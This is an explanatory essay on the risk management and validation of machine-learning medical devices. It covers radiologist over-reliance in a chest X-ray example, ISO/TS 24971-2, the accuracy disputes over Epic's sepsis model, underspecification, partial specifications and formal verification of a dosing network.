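P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Both can be below 1 even if the software is certain to fail. In the Johner Institute's example, a program displays the wrong medicine, but somebody may notice before the patient takes it, and a patient who takes it may tolerate it.

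For the X-ray model, the rule still makes sense in classification. A low error rate should not justify a lower class, because the class also governs the ordinary code around the model, and that code's failure rate is unknown. It is less clear whether a miss is a "software failure". Under the 2006 wording it was not, because the model had not departed from any specification. The textbook's definition of failure would include it, and that is the safer reading.

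Risk estimation is different, because the manufacturer can measure the model's error rate by counting errors on labelled X-rays. For ordinary software, the Johner Institute suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a firm that develops professionally and tests close to 100% of the relevant code should be able to assume a failure probability of at most 1 in 100 per use. The manufacturer therefore knows more about how often the model fails than about how often the code around it does.

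### Counting the missed patients

In an example with invented figures, hospitals use the device on 100,000 X-rays a year, and 2,000 of them show a collapsed lung. The model misses 8% of these. It missed 10% in its test, but the test only estimates the true rate.

| | Radiologists stay alert | Radiologists rely on the model |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays showing a collapsed lung | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Missed by the model (8%) | 160 | 160 |
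| Share of those misses that radiologists catch | 90% | 70% |
| Missed by both | 16 | 48 |

The model is the same in both columns, but the number of patients everyone misses triples with a different assumption about how carefully radiologists read unflagged X-rays. If the manufacturer had set a limit of 20 such patients a year, the device would pass in the first column and fail in the second.

The device can also be better or worse than having no device, depending on how much radiologists rely on it. Suppose that radiologists working alone would miss 40 of the 2,000: 16 of the 160 that the model misses and 24 of the 1,840 that it flags. If they confirm every correct flag, the device prevents those 24 misses. Total misses then fall from 40 to 16 with alert radiologists, but rise to 48 with radiologists who rely on the model. The device breaks even if radiologists catch 75% of the cases that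 the model misses. These totals ignore the benefit of treating flagged patients sooner, which the manufacturer would have to weigh separately.

A common way of recording risk could hide the difference that radiologists make. Manufacturers often use a matrix of probability classes and severity classes. The Johner Institute notes that each probability class usually spans two orders of magnitude, and reassures manufacturers that they therefore don't need a very precise estimate. The 16 patients missed with an alert radiologist are 1.6 per 10,000 X-rays, the 48 missed with a careless one are 4.8, and the 160 missed if radiologists catch none of the model's misses are 16. If one class ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the matrix would show the same risk in all three cases.

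FMEA has a similar weakness. It multiplies scores for how often a failure occurs, how severe it is and how likely it is to go undetected. On the scale in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), the top band for detection covers every failure with more than a 20% chance of going unnoticed. A model's misses would therefore get the same detection score whether radiologists overlook 30% of them or 90%. The paper acknowledges that such scores are subjective because reliable data are often missing, and questions whether multiplying them makes sense.

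### The radiologist as a risk control

This calculation treats the radiologist as a risk control, which IEC 62304 allows. According to the Johner Institute, the controls outside the software that can lower its safety class include a user who checks values before anybody acts on them. If the manufacturer argues that radiologists reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the X-ray software could drop from class C to class A, which requires no architectural design, detailed design or unit verification. An optimistic assumption about radiologists would then lower both the estimated risk and the amount of engineering evidence behind the software.

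The manufacturer has to verify that the control works. The Johner Institute says that for controls that depend on people, this usually requires usability tests, in which typical users work with the device under realistic conditions. These tests work well for finding confusing screens, but over-reliance is harder to test because the model rarely makes the errors that would reveal it. The model misses one collapsed lung for every 625 X-rays, so a session with 200 ordinary images would probably contain no misses. The testers could add more, but radiologists who see ten misses in an afternoon may stop trusting the model, and the test would then overestimate how carefully they read in normal work. Reliance may also grow over months in which the model is nearly always right.

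If the model's specificity is 95%, it also wrongly flags 4,900 of the 98,000 X-rays without a collapsed lung, against 1,840 correct flags. Nearly three in four flags are then false, and radiologists may begin to ignore them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a volume of symposium papers from the Upper Rhine region, notes that alarm rates relate to the probability of a hazardous situation but don't give the probability of harm, because it is unclear whether users will react correctly. It also notes that the usability standard, IEC 62366, requires the final evaluation to use the finished device or an equivalent version. After retraining, a firm would have to ask whether its old evidence about how radiologists respond to the flags still applies.

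Multiplying the two error rates is risky even if nobody over-relies on the model. The 90% catch rate has to hold for the 160 X-rays that the model missed, and these may be difficult for radiologists too, for example because the patient was lying flat. A catch rate measured on all collapsed lungs would then be too high. The Johner Institute says more generally that engineers often cannot calculate a combined probability of failure by multiplying the individual probabilities.

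Monitoring after release can correct the estimate, but slowly. If both the model and the radiologist miss a collapsed lung, the hospital finds out only if the patient returns or somebody rereads the image. Even at the worse figure of 48 such misses a year, a second radiologist would have to reread about 1,900 unflagged X-rays to find one, and at 16 a year, about 5,800.

A manufacturer can make the outcome depend less on the radiologist's vigilance. It could avoid marking unflagged images as "clear", or require the radiologist to record a finding before seeing the model's result. The second option would not fully work here, because the device changes the reading order, so an image near the bottom of the list already looks less urgent. IEC 62366-3, a usability standard for medical devices that use machine learning, may offer more guidance, but the Johner Institute lists it as under development.

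### What ISO/TS 24971-2 adds

In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, a technical specification on applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning (ISO, 2026). Its forerunner was TIR34971, a 2023 guide from the US-based Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) and the British Standards Institution (BSI). It grew out of a 2022 consensus report, which AAMI (2023) describes as the first AI-related guidance of its kind that the FDA recognised. Barbella (2023) reported that the two organisations planned to propose the guide as an international standard.

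The specification adds no new risk management process and does not expand the requirements of ISO 14971. It follows the clauses of ISO 14971 in order and explains what each could mean for a learned model. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) approves of this approach because firms can use the guidance within the systems they already have. The specification therefore also leaves firms as much freedom as ISO 14971 does, including the freedom to choose which risks are acceptable.

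The final draft in SIST's *Medical devices* (2026) advises manufacturers to set the model's acceptance criteria while they are still developing the concept. Otherwise the test results could influence the criteria, and a firm that measured a sensitivity of 83% might then set the minimum at 80%. The draft also separates these criteria from the criteria for acceptable risk. For example, the X-ray model meets its sensitivity target in both columns of the calculation, but it meets the limit of 20 missed patients in only one.

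Under the draft, the risk management team should include people who understand machine learning, software validation and computing platforms. It should also include someone who knows the clinical workflow and can judge what the model's results mean in practice, and another member who understands usability, including how users might misinterpret the output. The clinical and usability members are the most likely to question a catch rate of 90%.

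Annex B is a table of examples. According to NSF, its 15 rows link hazards to foreseeable sequences of events, hazardous situations, harms and possible controls. They cover topics such as data quality, overfitting (when a model fits its training data too closely to work well on new data), bias and overtrust. NSF considers the table the most useful part of the document in practice, and says firms can check their own hazard analyses against it. Because the table includes overtrust, it is harder for a manufacturer to leave the radiologist's reliance out of the risk file, although the manufacturer can't learn from the entry whether the catch rate is 90% or 70%.

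Annex D describes six levels of autonomy, from manual support at level 0 to full autonomy with continuous learning at level 5. As autonomy increases, fewer people can stop a wrong output before it causes harm. If the X-ray device issued final reports without a radiologist, all 160 misses would reach patients. The August 2025 draft, in ISO (2025), described devices that select and carry out a treatment with little or no direct user action, "but only with human oversight". The 2026 draft instead calls oversight critical for safe application, which is more a recommendation than a condition.

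Clause 10 covers the period after release and distinguishes improving the concept, retraining the model and continuous learning. In planned retraining, the firm collects patient data, updates the parameters and can test the new fixed version before releasing it. In continuous learning, the parameters can change with each new patient. An error rate of 8% measured one week may not apply the next, so the risk estimate has to rely on limits to how far the model can drift. NSF says that where monitoring matters for safety, the risk management plan should now define what triggers retraining, when to return to an earlier version, how often to check for drift, and how to track versions of the model and its data.

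The specification does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF calls this boundary "conceptually leaky" because such models also fit the specification's definition of machine learning. For example, a manufacturer that adapts a large pre-trained model to sort X-rays into two groups would have to decide whether the specification applies to its device and justify the decision in its risk file.

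### Should the specification tell firms how to measure risk?

NSF mainly criticizes the document for telling manufacturers what to worry about but rarely how much, or how to measure it. The document mentions test sample size, label reliability and drift-detection thresholds but develops none of them. NSF warns that a risk file may not survive serious scrutiny even if it is well formatted and cites the specification at every clause. A firm could list "overtrust" as a hazard, enter "radiologist reviews all images" as the control, estimate a low probability and do nothing further.

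NSF also concedes that this level of detail is "arguably appropriate" for a technical specification, and there is a good case for leaving the numbers to manufacturers. ISO 14971 covers everything from implants to software, and ISO's general guidance on the standard (ISO, 2020) lets a firm set different risk criteria for each type of device. A miss rate of 8% might be acceptable in a tool that reorders a list a radiologist reads anyway, but intolerable in one that sends patients home. A single number would be too strict for some devices and too lax for others, and methods for measuring drift may improve faster than a committee can revise its text.

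Some standards do set numerical limits, however. The earlier edition of ISO's guidance gives the example of leakage current, the small current that can escape from electrical equipment into a person. IEC 60601-1 limits this current and specifies how to measure it. A manufacturer that meets the limits may treat that risk as acceptable unless there is objective evidence to the contrary. This works because a given current affects the body in much the same way whichever machine it comes from. The harm from a missed diagnosis depends on the disease, the hospital and the people who check the result, so a universal limit for learned models would be hard to defend.

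The measurement method is easier to standardise than the limit. A specification could require manufacturers to test how much clinicians rely on the device by planting a stated number of errors, to report how often clinicians caught them, and to repeat the risk estimate with a lower catch rate. Each manufacturer could still argue for its own acceptable result. For the X-ray device, this rule would have put both estimates, 16 and 48, in the risk file, and the reviewer could have asked for evidence that 16 was closer to the truth.

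## Can a test set replace a specification?

A separate test set might stand in for the missing rule for recognising a collapsed lung, although a training set cannot. The test set and the acceptance criteria would then together define the required behaviour, for example "flag at least 85% of the collapsed lungs in patients like these". The test set would have to be large, correctly labelled and representative of the patients the device will be used on, and the firm would have to finalise the criteria before the test.

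This idea has merit because a test on unseen patients measures how common errors are, whether or not anyone understands the model, whereas process standards rely on rigorous development to keep errors down. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe such a test as a kind of contract, but it covers only the model's aggregate performance on future data from the same source.

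### How much 300 cases can show

Suppose that an improved version of the X-ray model flags 276 of the 300 collapsed lungs in its test, a sensitivity of 92%. Wilson's method gives the two ends of the confidence interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured proportion, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 88.4% to 94.6%. The lower end is above 85%, so the model passes. The interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of n, so halving it takes about four times as many patients.

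Suppose 20 of the 300 images came from portable machines, which staff wheel to patients who are too ill to move. The model flagged 18 of them. Its measured sensitivity for these patients is 90%, but the interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the model might miss three in ten of them or almost none. If the measured sensitivity stayed at 90%, the firm would need about 200 portable cases to raise the lower end to 85%.

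The overall pass offers these patients little protection. If the model had found only 10 of the 20 portable cases, it would have found 268 of 300 overall, with a lower end of about 85.3%, and still passed. A separate criterion for portable images would address this, but every group with its own criterion also needs its own cases. Five yes-or-no features, such as portable or fixed machine and child or adult, divide patients into 32 groups. At 200 cases per group, the test would need 6,400 collapsed lungs. If 2% of X-rays show one, as in the earlier example, the firm would have to collect at least 320,000 X-rays, and more if some groups are rare.

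### When failures must be very rare

Some functions need a failure rate so low that a good test should contain no failures at all. If the true probability of failure is p per case, the chance that n independent cases all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, testers need enough cases to push that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

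Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 test cases without a failure. If one case fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000. If the claim is about missed collapsed lungs, all 30,000 patients must have a collapsed lung, and finding them would take about 1.5 million X-rays.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), applied similar reasoning to aircraft. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running one copy of such a system would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), considered whether other evidence, including redundancy and good engineering practice, could make up for what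 testing can't show. They concluded that even a combination would often fall short by several orders of magnitude.

Butler and Finelli's figures depend on how often a system receives an input. A flight controller takes ten or more a second, so a ten-hour flight contains hundreds of thousands of chances to fail. For a system that receives one input a day and needs a tenth of a second to process it in a test, the expected test time for the same target falls to about 1.3 years. A diagnostic model is closer to this case, because it can work through an archive of old X-rays much faster than a hospital produces new ones. But Butler and Finelli add that somebody also has to determine whether each answer is correct. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more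 of the doubt now concerned whether the "test oracle", the source of the right answers, could be trusted. They also rejected some readers' assumption that they had set a fixed numerical limit for all systems.

Because a radiologist reads every image, the X-ray device does not need a tiny error rate, and a few hundred or a few thousand positive cases are enough to determine whether its average sensitivity is high enough. A tool that sends patients home without another check might need a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, and demonstrating that takes about 3,000 positive cases without a miss. Collecting that many would be expensive but possible for a common disease.

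Automatic treatment is much harder to test. A model that sets the rate of an insulin pump every five minutes, with nobody checking, makes about 105,000 decisions a year for each patient. A dangerous error in 1 of every 10,000 decisions would mean about ten a year per patient. Keeping dangerous errors to one per 1,000 patients a year requires an error rate of about 1 in 100 million. Testers would need some 300 million independent decisions with no dangerous error to show that. Readings taken five minutes apart from the same patient are not independent, so even a huge archive may contain far fewer independent cases than readings. No realistic test set could support a claim of such a low error rate without other safeguards.

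### Who decides the right answer?

These calculations assume that the labels are correct. Suppose that 1,000 patients in a test set have a collapsed lung, but the radiologists who labelled the images missed 50 faint cases. The model flags 874 of the 950 labelled cases, for a measured sensitivity of 92%, but only 10 of the 50 missed ones. Its true sensitivity is therefore 88.4%, and the test counts those ten correct flags as false alarms. If the firm collects a hundred times as many images labelled by the same radiologists, the interval will narrow around 92% and its lower end will move further from the true value.

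The firm could label its X-rays more accurately by using patients who also had a CT scan, which shows small amounts of air that a plain X-ray may miss. Those patients are not typical, though, since doctors had a reason to order the scan.

For some conditions, people disagree about what should count as a case. One is sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. The company developed and validated this first version on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so it had plenty of cases.

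Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and measured an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only 12% of those patients developed sepsis.

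In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes much of the gap between the accuracy Epic claimed and the accuracy the Michigan team measured to their different definitions of the onset and timing of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and removed scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong. Both sides could have run their tests correctly and still disagreed about what the model was supposed to predict. A specification is meant to settle that question, which someone has to do before anyone can build a test set.

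Timing can mislead in another way. A later evaluation covered 77,000 adults at the same university's hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), the model looks accurate when researchers include predictions made after patients have been tested or treated for sepsis, by which time their doctors already suspect it. The equivalent for the X-ray device would be an image showing a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model could score well by recognising the tube but be useless for patients who have not had one yet.

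FDA had not reviewed Epic's model when the Michigan team tested it. In 2022, FDA clarified that software giving a risk score for a condition should count as a device, and MedTech Dive reports that the agency later authorised its first AI sepsis tool, made by Prenosis. Hospitals were already using other AI sepsis tools without review. The 2021 result is good evidence that a developer's own test can mislead, but it does not show that FDA would have accepted that test.

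### New hospitals and changing patients

The confidence interval for the 300 collapsed lungs is calculated as if they were independent draws from all the patients the device will be used on. If they came from six hospitals, they may have much in common, such as the same scanners and ways of positioning patients. For questions about new hospitals, the sample size is closer to six than to 300. Even if the firm chose the six at random and the model worked well in every one, it could still fail in up to 39% of hospitals by the zero-failure formula. Getting that figure below 5% would take 59 randomly chosen hospitals without a failure, but manufacturers usually test wherever they can get data.

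*Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* cites two models that failed this way. One, which detected pneumonia on chest X-rays, generalised poorly from one hospital to others. The other diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patient traits and hospital routines, almost regardless of the X-ray. A clue from hospital routine can predict the diagnosis very well in a test set from the same hospital but be absent elsewhere.

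In outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model, AUROCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Different study methods may account for part of that range, but Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

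Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It used a different type of model, addressed earlier criticisms of the method and let each hospital adjust the parameters using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, all of which had adjusted the parameters this way. To compare the sites, they found the score cut-off at which the model caught 60% of each site's sepsis cases.

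| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that cut-off | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because no early blood count was available | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version beat the first at every site, and its AUROCs were broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had measured. Judged by AUROC alone, the developer's test was a good guide. But a hospital also has to choose a cut-off, and one hospital's cut-off was a poor guide to another's. The right cut-off varied from 14 to 37, and Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used Emory's cut-off of 37. Because each site had tuned its own copy, the study cannot separate the effect of the tuning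 from that of the patients.

The result also depends on what the researchers count. Sensitivity was 60% when they counted patients whose score crossed the cut-off at any time before they developed sepsis. When they counted individual scores from the last four hours before sepsis, 25% to 44% were above the same cut-off. An acceptance criterion of "60% sensitivity" is therefore incomplete without a definition of what is counted.

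Wong and colleagues labelled sepsis cases partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so they did not count patients whose sepsis nobody treated. They also do not say whether FDA has authorised the second version, so their results are not direct evidence about devices that have passed FDA review. Authorisation should matter more from now on, because CITI Program, which trains research staff, says that FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) still treats time-critical sepsis alerts as device functions.

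Even a test in the right hospital can go out of date, because the data a model receives in use can come to differ from the data it was built and tested on. This is called distribution shift, and it can happen without any change to the model. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes how sepsis alerts from Epic's first model jumped at 24 US hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, although cancelled operations had left them with fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because the remaining patients were probably sicker. Still, staff were suddenly working with an alarm that behaved differently from when the hospital had evaluated it.

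A change in the mix of patients can make a model fail a criterion it met in testing. Suppose the X-ray model's true sensitivity is 93% on images from fixed machines and 75% on portable ones. In the test, 1 in 15 collapsed lungs was on a portable image, so the overall sensitivity would be about 92%. In a hospital where 60% are on portable images, it would be about 82%, and the model would no longer meet its criterion. The firm could have predicted this drop if it had known both figures, but the test's 20 portable cases were too few to reveal them.

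### Ten models that pass the same test

The problems so far would affect any model trained on the same data in much the same way. D'Amour and colleagues identified a problem that can affect such models differently. They call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. The developer cannot use that test to choose between these models, so which one they get is partly a matter of luck.

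The researchers tried this on a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye. They adapted a pre-trained network using eye images from the United States and India, producing ten versions that differed only in the random numbers used to start the adaptation. The ten versions had similar AUROCs on a standard test set of 3,712 images, but their AUROCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

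Small samples produce more spread, so the team checked whether sample size could explain the result. A difference this large would have arisen by chance about 7 times in 1,000. The team also compared how two of the models' scores matched actual disease rates, for example whether about 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 had the disease. The two models' results were nearly identical on the four familiar camera types and clearly different on the fifth.

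A second experiment used ten versions of a model that classifies skin conditions, again with different random starts. The versions differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. For one type, with 798 images, the extra variation was larger than sampling noise would usually produce (p = 0.03), but noise could explain it for the other three types the team checked. One such result in four comparisons is weak evidence, and the team calls the analysis exploratory. The eye experiment is more convincing, although it involved only one unfamiliar camera.

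The ten eye models' performance diverged with the new camera, so a manufacturer has to measure each one. If the camera had simply made images harder to read, all ten should have got worse by a similar amount, and the manufacturer could have measured the drop once and allowed for it. The divergence also limits what the manufacturer can infer from an old test after retraining, regardless of whether it can reuse the test set.

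The finding is also a problem for process-based assurance. All ten models came from the same data, network design, code and team. A manufacturer could write one set of plans, requirements and reviews that fitted every version, and the only differences would be the random starting numbers and the resulting parameter file. Yet the versions behaved differently on photographs from the new, fifth camera, and a reviewer could not tell from the records or the standard test which one to prefer. Photographs from that camera would help the reviewer choose, while more from the four familiar cameras would add little.

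D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend stress tests, which check particular behaviours that the ordinary test does not guarantee. The X-ray firm could train several versions without any images from one make of machine, then choose the version that does best on those images. It would then need images from another make for an unbiased final test, because it had used the first set to choose the version. In 2022, *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* still listed underspecification among the field's severe challenges, and also recommended thorough testing on data unlike the training set. Such tests can only cover differences that somebody thought of and could find data for, so few hospitals could have tested a sepsis model on patients with COVID-19 before 2020.

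### Don't regulators accept drugs on similar evidence?

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers still debate how it works. Regulators approve drugs because trials show that they help, without requiring a full account of the mechanism, so it seems unfair to require one for a neural network.

Devices are like drugs in that a good trial can show that they benefit patients on average, however they work. Trials of both are also limited in how well they can rule out rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has liver failure, the trial shows only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000. Regulators accept this limit and watch for rare effects after approval.

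A learned model, like a drug, can also carry warnings about patients whom the evidence doesn't cover. FDA (2026) cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis device in April 2026. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* lists groups for whom the company has not validated it, including children, maternity patients and people within 90 minutes of surgery. In one respect a model is easier to control than a drug, because every copy of a parameter file is identical, whereas a factory has to check each batch of tablets.

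A drug trial randomly assigns patients to the drug or an alternative and measures what happens to them. A test set is used only to compare a model's outputs with labels, and doing so changes nobody's treatment. A trial of the X-ray device would count the patients who went home with an untreated collapsed lung, including any whom a radiologist missed because the device didn't flag the X-ray. The test set can't be used to count those misses because it doesn't include the radiologist's decisions. Even the 2026 sepsis study, which observed a model in live use, was not designed to measure the model's effect on outcomes such as deaths, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge.

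A drug's effect also depends mostly on human bodies, which vary less between hospitals than scanners, record systems and test-ordering habits do. Replacing a scanner may change a network's output for an X-ray without changing how lithium affects a patient. Some drugs do lose their effect as circumstances change. Bacteria can become resistant to antibiotics, for example, so hospitals monitor resistance.

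Chemists can check whether two tablets contain the same active ingredient, but nobody has an equivalent check for two parameter files from the same training process. The ten eye models show why a shared origin and similar test scores are not enough to establish that two models are equivalent. The comparison with drugs is therefore a good argument for trials of devices in the hospitals that will use them, with new evidence when the model or its surroundings change, but a much weaker one for approval based on 300 labelled X-rays.

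## How much of a learned model's behaviour can be specified?

Nobody can write a complete rule for recognising a collapsed lung, but parts of one are easy to write. An X-ray of a hand cannot show a collapsed lung, and the model's answer should not depend on which corner of the image holds the hospital's label. Rules like these are partial specifications, which fix only some of the required behaviour. Each applies to every image that fits its description, whereas a test set covers only the images in it.

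Salay and Czarnecki propose that the car standard require developers to write the strongest partial specification they can for a learned component, instead of a complete one, together with written requirements for the data. A stronger partial specification leaves less of the component's function dependent on what the model learned.

### Kinds of partial specification

In the table, f is the model, x and y are inputs, g is a change to an input and h is a change to an output. The medical examples are invented.

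| Kind of rule | Form | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the output | If x meets condition A, f(x) meets condition B | If blood glucose is below 70 mg/dL, the insulin dose is zero. |
| Irrelevant change (invariant) | f(g(x)) = f(x) | Moving the hospital's label to another corner does not change the flag. |
| Matching change (equivariant) | f(g(x)) = h(f(x)) | Mirroring a chest X-ray changes the answer from "left lung" to "right lung". |
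| Direction (monotonicity) | If x ≤ y, then f(x) ≤ f(y) | With everything else equal, a higher glucose reading never lowers the insulin dose. |
| Data requirement | A condition on a whole set of cases | At least 200 collapsed lungs in the test set come from portable machines. |

Bounds work well for a dose, which is a number with a known dangerous range, but they are less useful for a yes-or-no answer. In Salay and Czarnecki's example, an object more than 8 feet tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian. An upright object that fits their description by body parts almost certainly is one, but the description misses someone in a wheelchair. For the X-ray device, "the image must show a chest" is easy to check but excludes almost no image a hospital would send. A rule that decided many real cases would have to refer to lung edges and blood vessels, which raises the grounding problem again.

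Direction rules are easier to write when the inputs are measurements that doctors already understand, but the rules can still be wrong. Both very high and very low white blood cell counts can be signs of sepsis, so a rule that a higher count never lowers the risk score would force the model to make errors on some patients. A doctor can at least read the rule and object to it, which nobody can do with the model's parameters.

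Some data requirements also concern the outputs. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a known distribution, such as the heights of pedestrians, can reveal that a large set of answers looks odd, though it cannot show whether any one answer is right. With the error rates assumed earlier, the X-ray device would flag about 7% of images. If one hospital's rate rose to 15%, the firm would know something had changed, but not whether it was the patients or the scanner.

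Developers can generate extra training images from an invariant, choose a type of network that respects it, penalise violations during training, check the finished model against it and use it to monitor the model's outputs in use. But a model that never flagged anything would satisfy every invariant, so invariants can only supplement a test of accuracy.

An accuracy test can also miss failures that an invariant would catch. *Structured Visual Evidence Decomposition for Evidence-Grounded Multimodal Screening* (2026) describes a system that screens people for sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Blurring the images changed the prediction for 63 of 642 people, but overall accuracy barely moved, so almost as many predictions must have become right as became wrong.

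Other models are steadier. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026) tested a model that outlines organs on abdominal CT scans. It failed on 0.67% of the original image slices, and none of ten simulated changes raised that rate significantly. But the changes were moderate, and real ones can be more severe. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) cites an earlier study of brain MRI in which a model's performance fell sharply when scanners and protocols differed from those in its training data.

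A model's answer can justifiably change when an image is blurred, because enough blur will hide the edge of a lung from anybody. An invariant for images therefore needs a limit on how much the image may be altered.

### Requirements drawn from human perception

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set that limit by measuring how changes to an image affect human decisions. They argue that if a change does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the model's either. They tried this on car recognition, with eight kinds of change including blur, frost, brightness and noise.

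They first needed a common scale, since "ten units of brightness" means little next to "ten units of frost". They used visual information fidelity (VIF), a published measure of how much of an image's visual information survives a change:

amount of change = 1 − VIF

The amount of change counts as zero if the change is invisible or improves the image. About 2,000 people then looked at original and altered pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each kind of change, the researchers sorted 1,000 pairs of images by the amount of change and looked for the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly. For frost, accuracy held until the amount of change reached 0.84.

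This gives a requirement that a program can check: on images with up to 0.84 of frost, the model must be at least as accurate as on the originals. A second requirement, for images with up to 0.91 of frost, is that the share of answers that stay the same must be no lower than it is after barely visible changes. Testing this consistency requires no labels, which would be an advantage in medicine, where labels are expensive and sometimes wrong.

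None of the 13 image models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but some lost little accuracy. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from about 99.5% to 99.1% when the researchers added noise, whereas another model's fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when they changed the contrast. The test was also strict, because a model had to show with 95% confidence that it lost no accuracy. Even a model that lost none would usually fail, since its measured loss would be as likely to be slightly above zero as below. A manufacturer could fix this by stating a tolerable loss in advance, such as one percentage point.

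Testing against the consistency requirement revealed a weakness that accuracy scores had not shown. On compressed images, one model ranked second of seven for accuracy on an existing benchmark but last for consistency.

A radiology firm could not reuse these limits, because they depend on both the images and the viewers. The frost limit for accuracy was 0.84 on one collection of photographs and 0.61 on another with lower resolution, and the firm's viewers would have to be radiologists. Hu and colleagues collected 80,000 judgements for their main experiment. At ten seconds per judgement, a similar study would take about 220 hours of radiologists' time, which a large manufacturer could afford.

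The measure of change is a bigger worry. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that ways of judging image quality do not always agree, and that a neural network can make a picture look sharper while distorting its details. The line at the edge of a collapsed lung takes up very few pixels, so a change that erased it could still score as small. The firm would therefore have to confirm that radiologists could still find a collapsed lung after each kind of change.

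### What formal verification proves

Testing an invariant means trying examples of it. Formal verification of a neural network instead tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined region, even if the region contains infinitely many inputs. The general form is:

for every x in region R, f(x) is in the safe set S

A common method uses the range of each input to calculate the range of values that each layer of the network could produce. These calculated ranges are wider than the true ones, so if the whole calculated output range is safe, the property is proved. If not, the tool splits the input region into smaller pieces and tries again until it proves the property, finds an input that breaks it (a counterexample) or runs out of time.

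Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, applied this to a small network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys and too little may leave the infection untreated. The network has about 9,000 parameters and takes five inputs: the drug's concentration in the blood, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The property is:

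for every c from 0 to C, c + k × f(c) ≤ C

Here c is the current concentration, C is the highest safe concentration, f(c) is the dose the network outputs, and k is the peak rise in concentration caused by one unit of the drug. The other four inputs can take any value within set ranges, such as ages 18 to 89 and weights of 50 to 100 kg.

A verification tool checks this property for a single dose. Sirman and colleagues then used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to extend the result to any number of doses, which no finite set of tests could do. The doses are far enough apart that each peaks before the next is given, so the drug already in the blood can only decline. If each new dose keeps the total at or below C, the level is still at or below C when the next dose is due, and the same argument applies.

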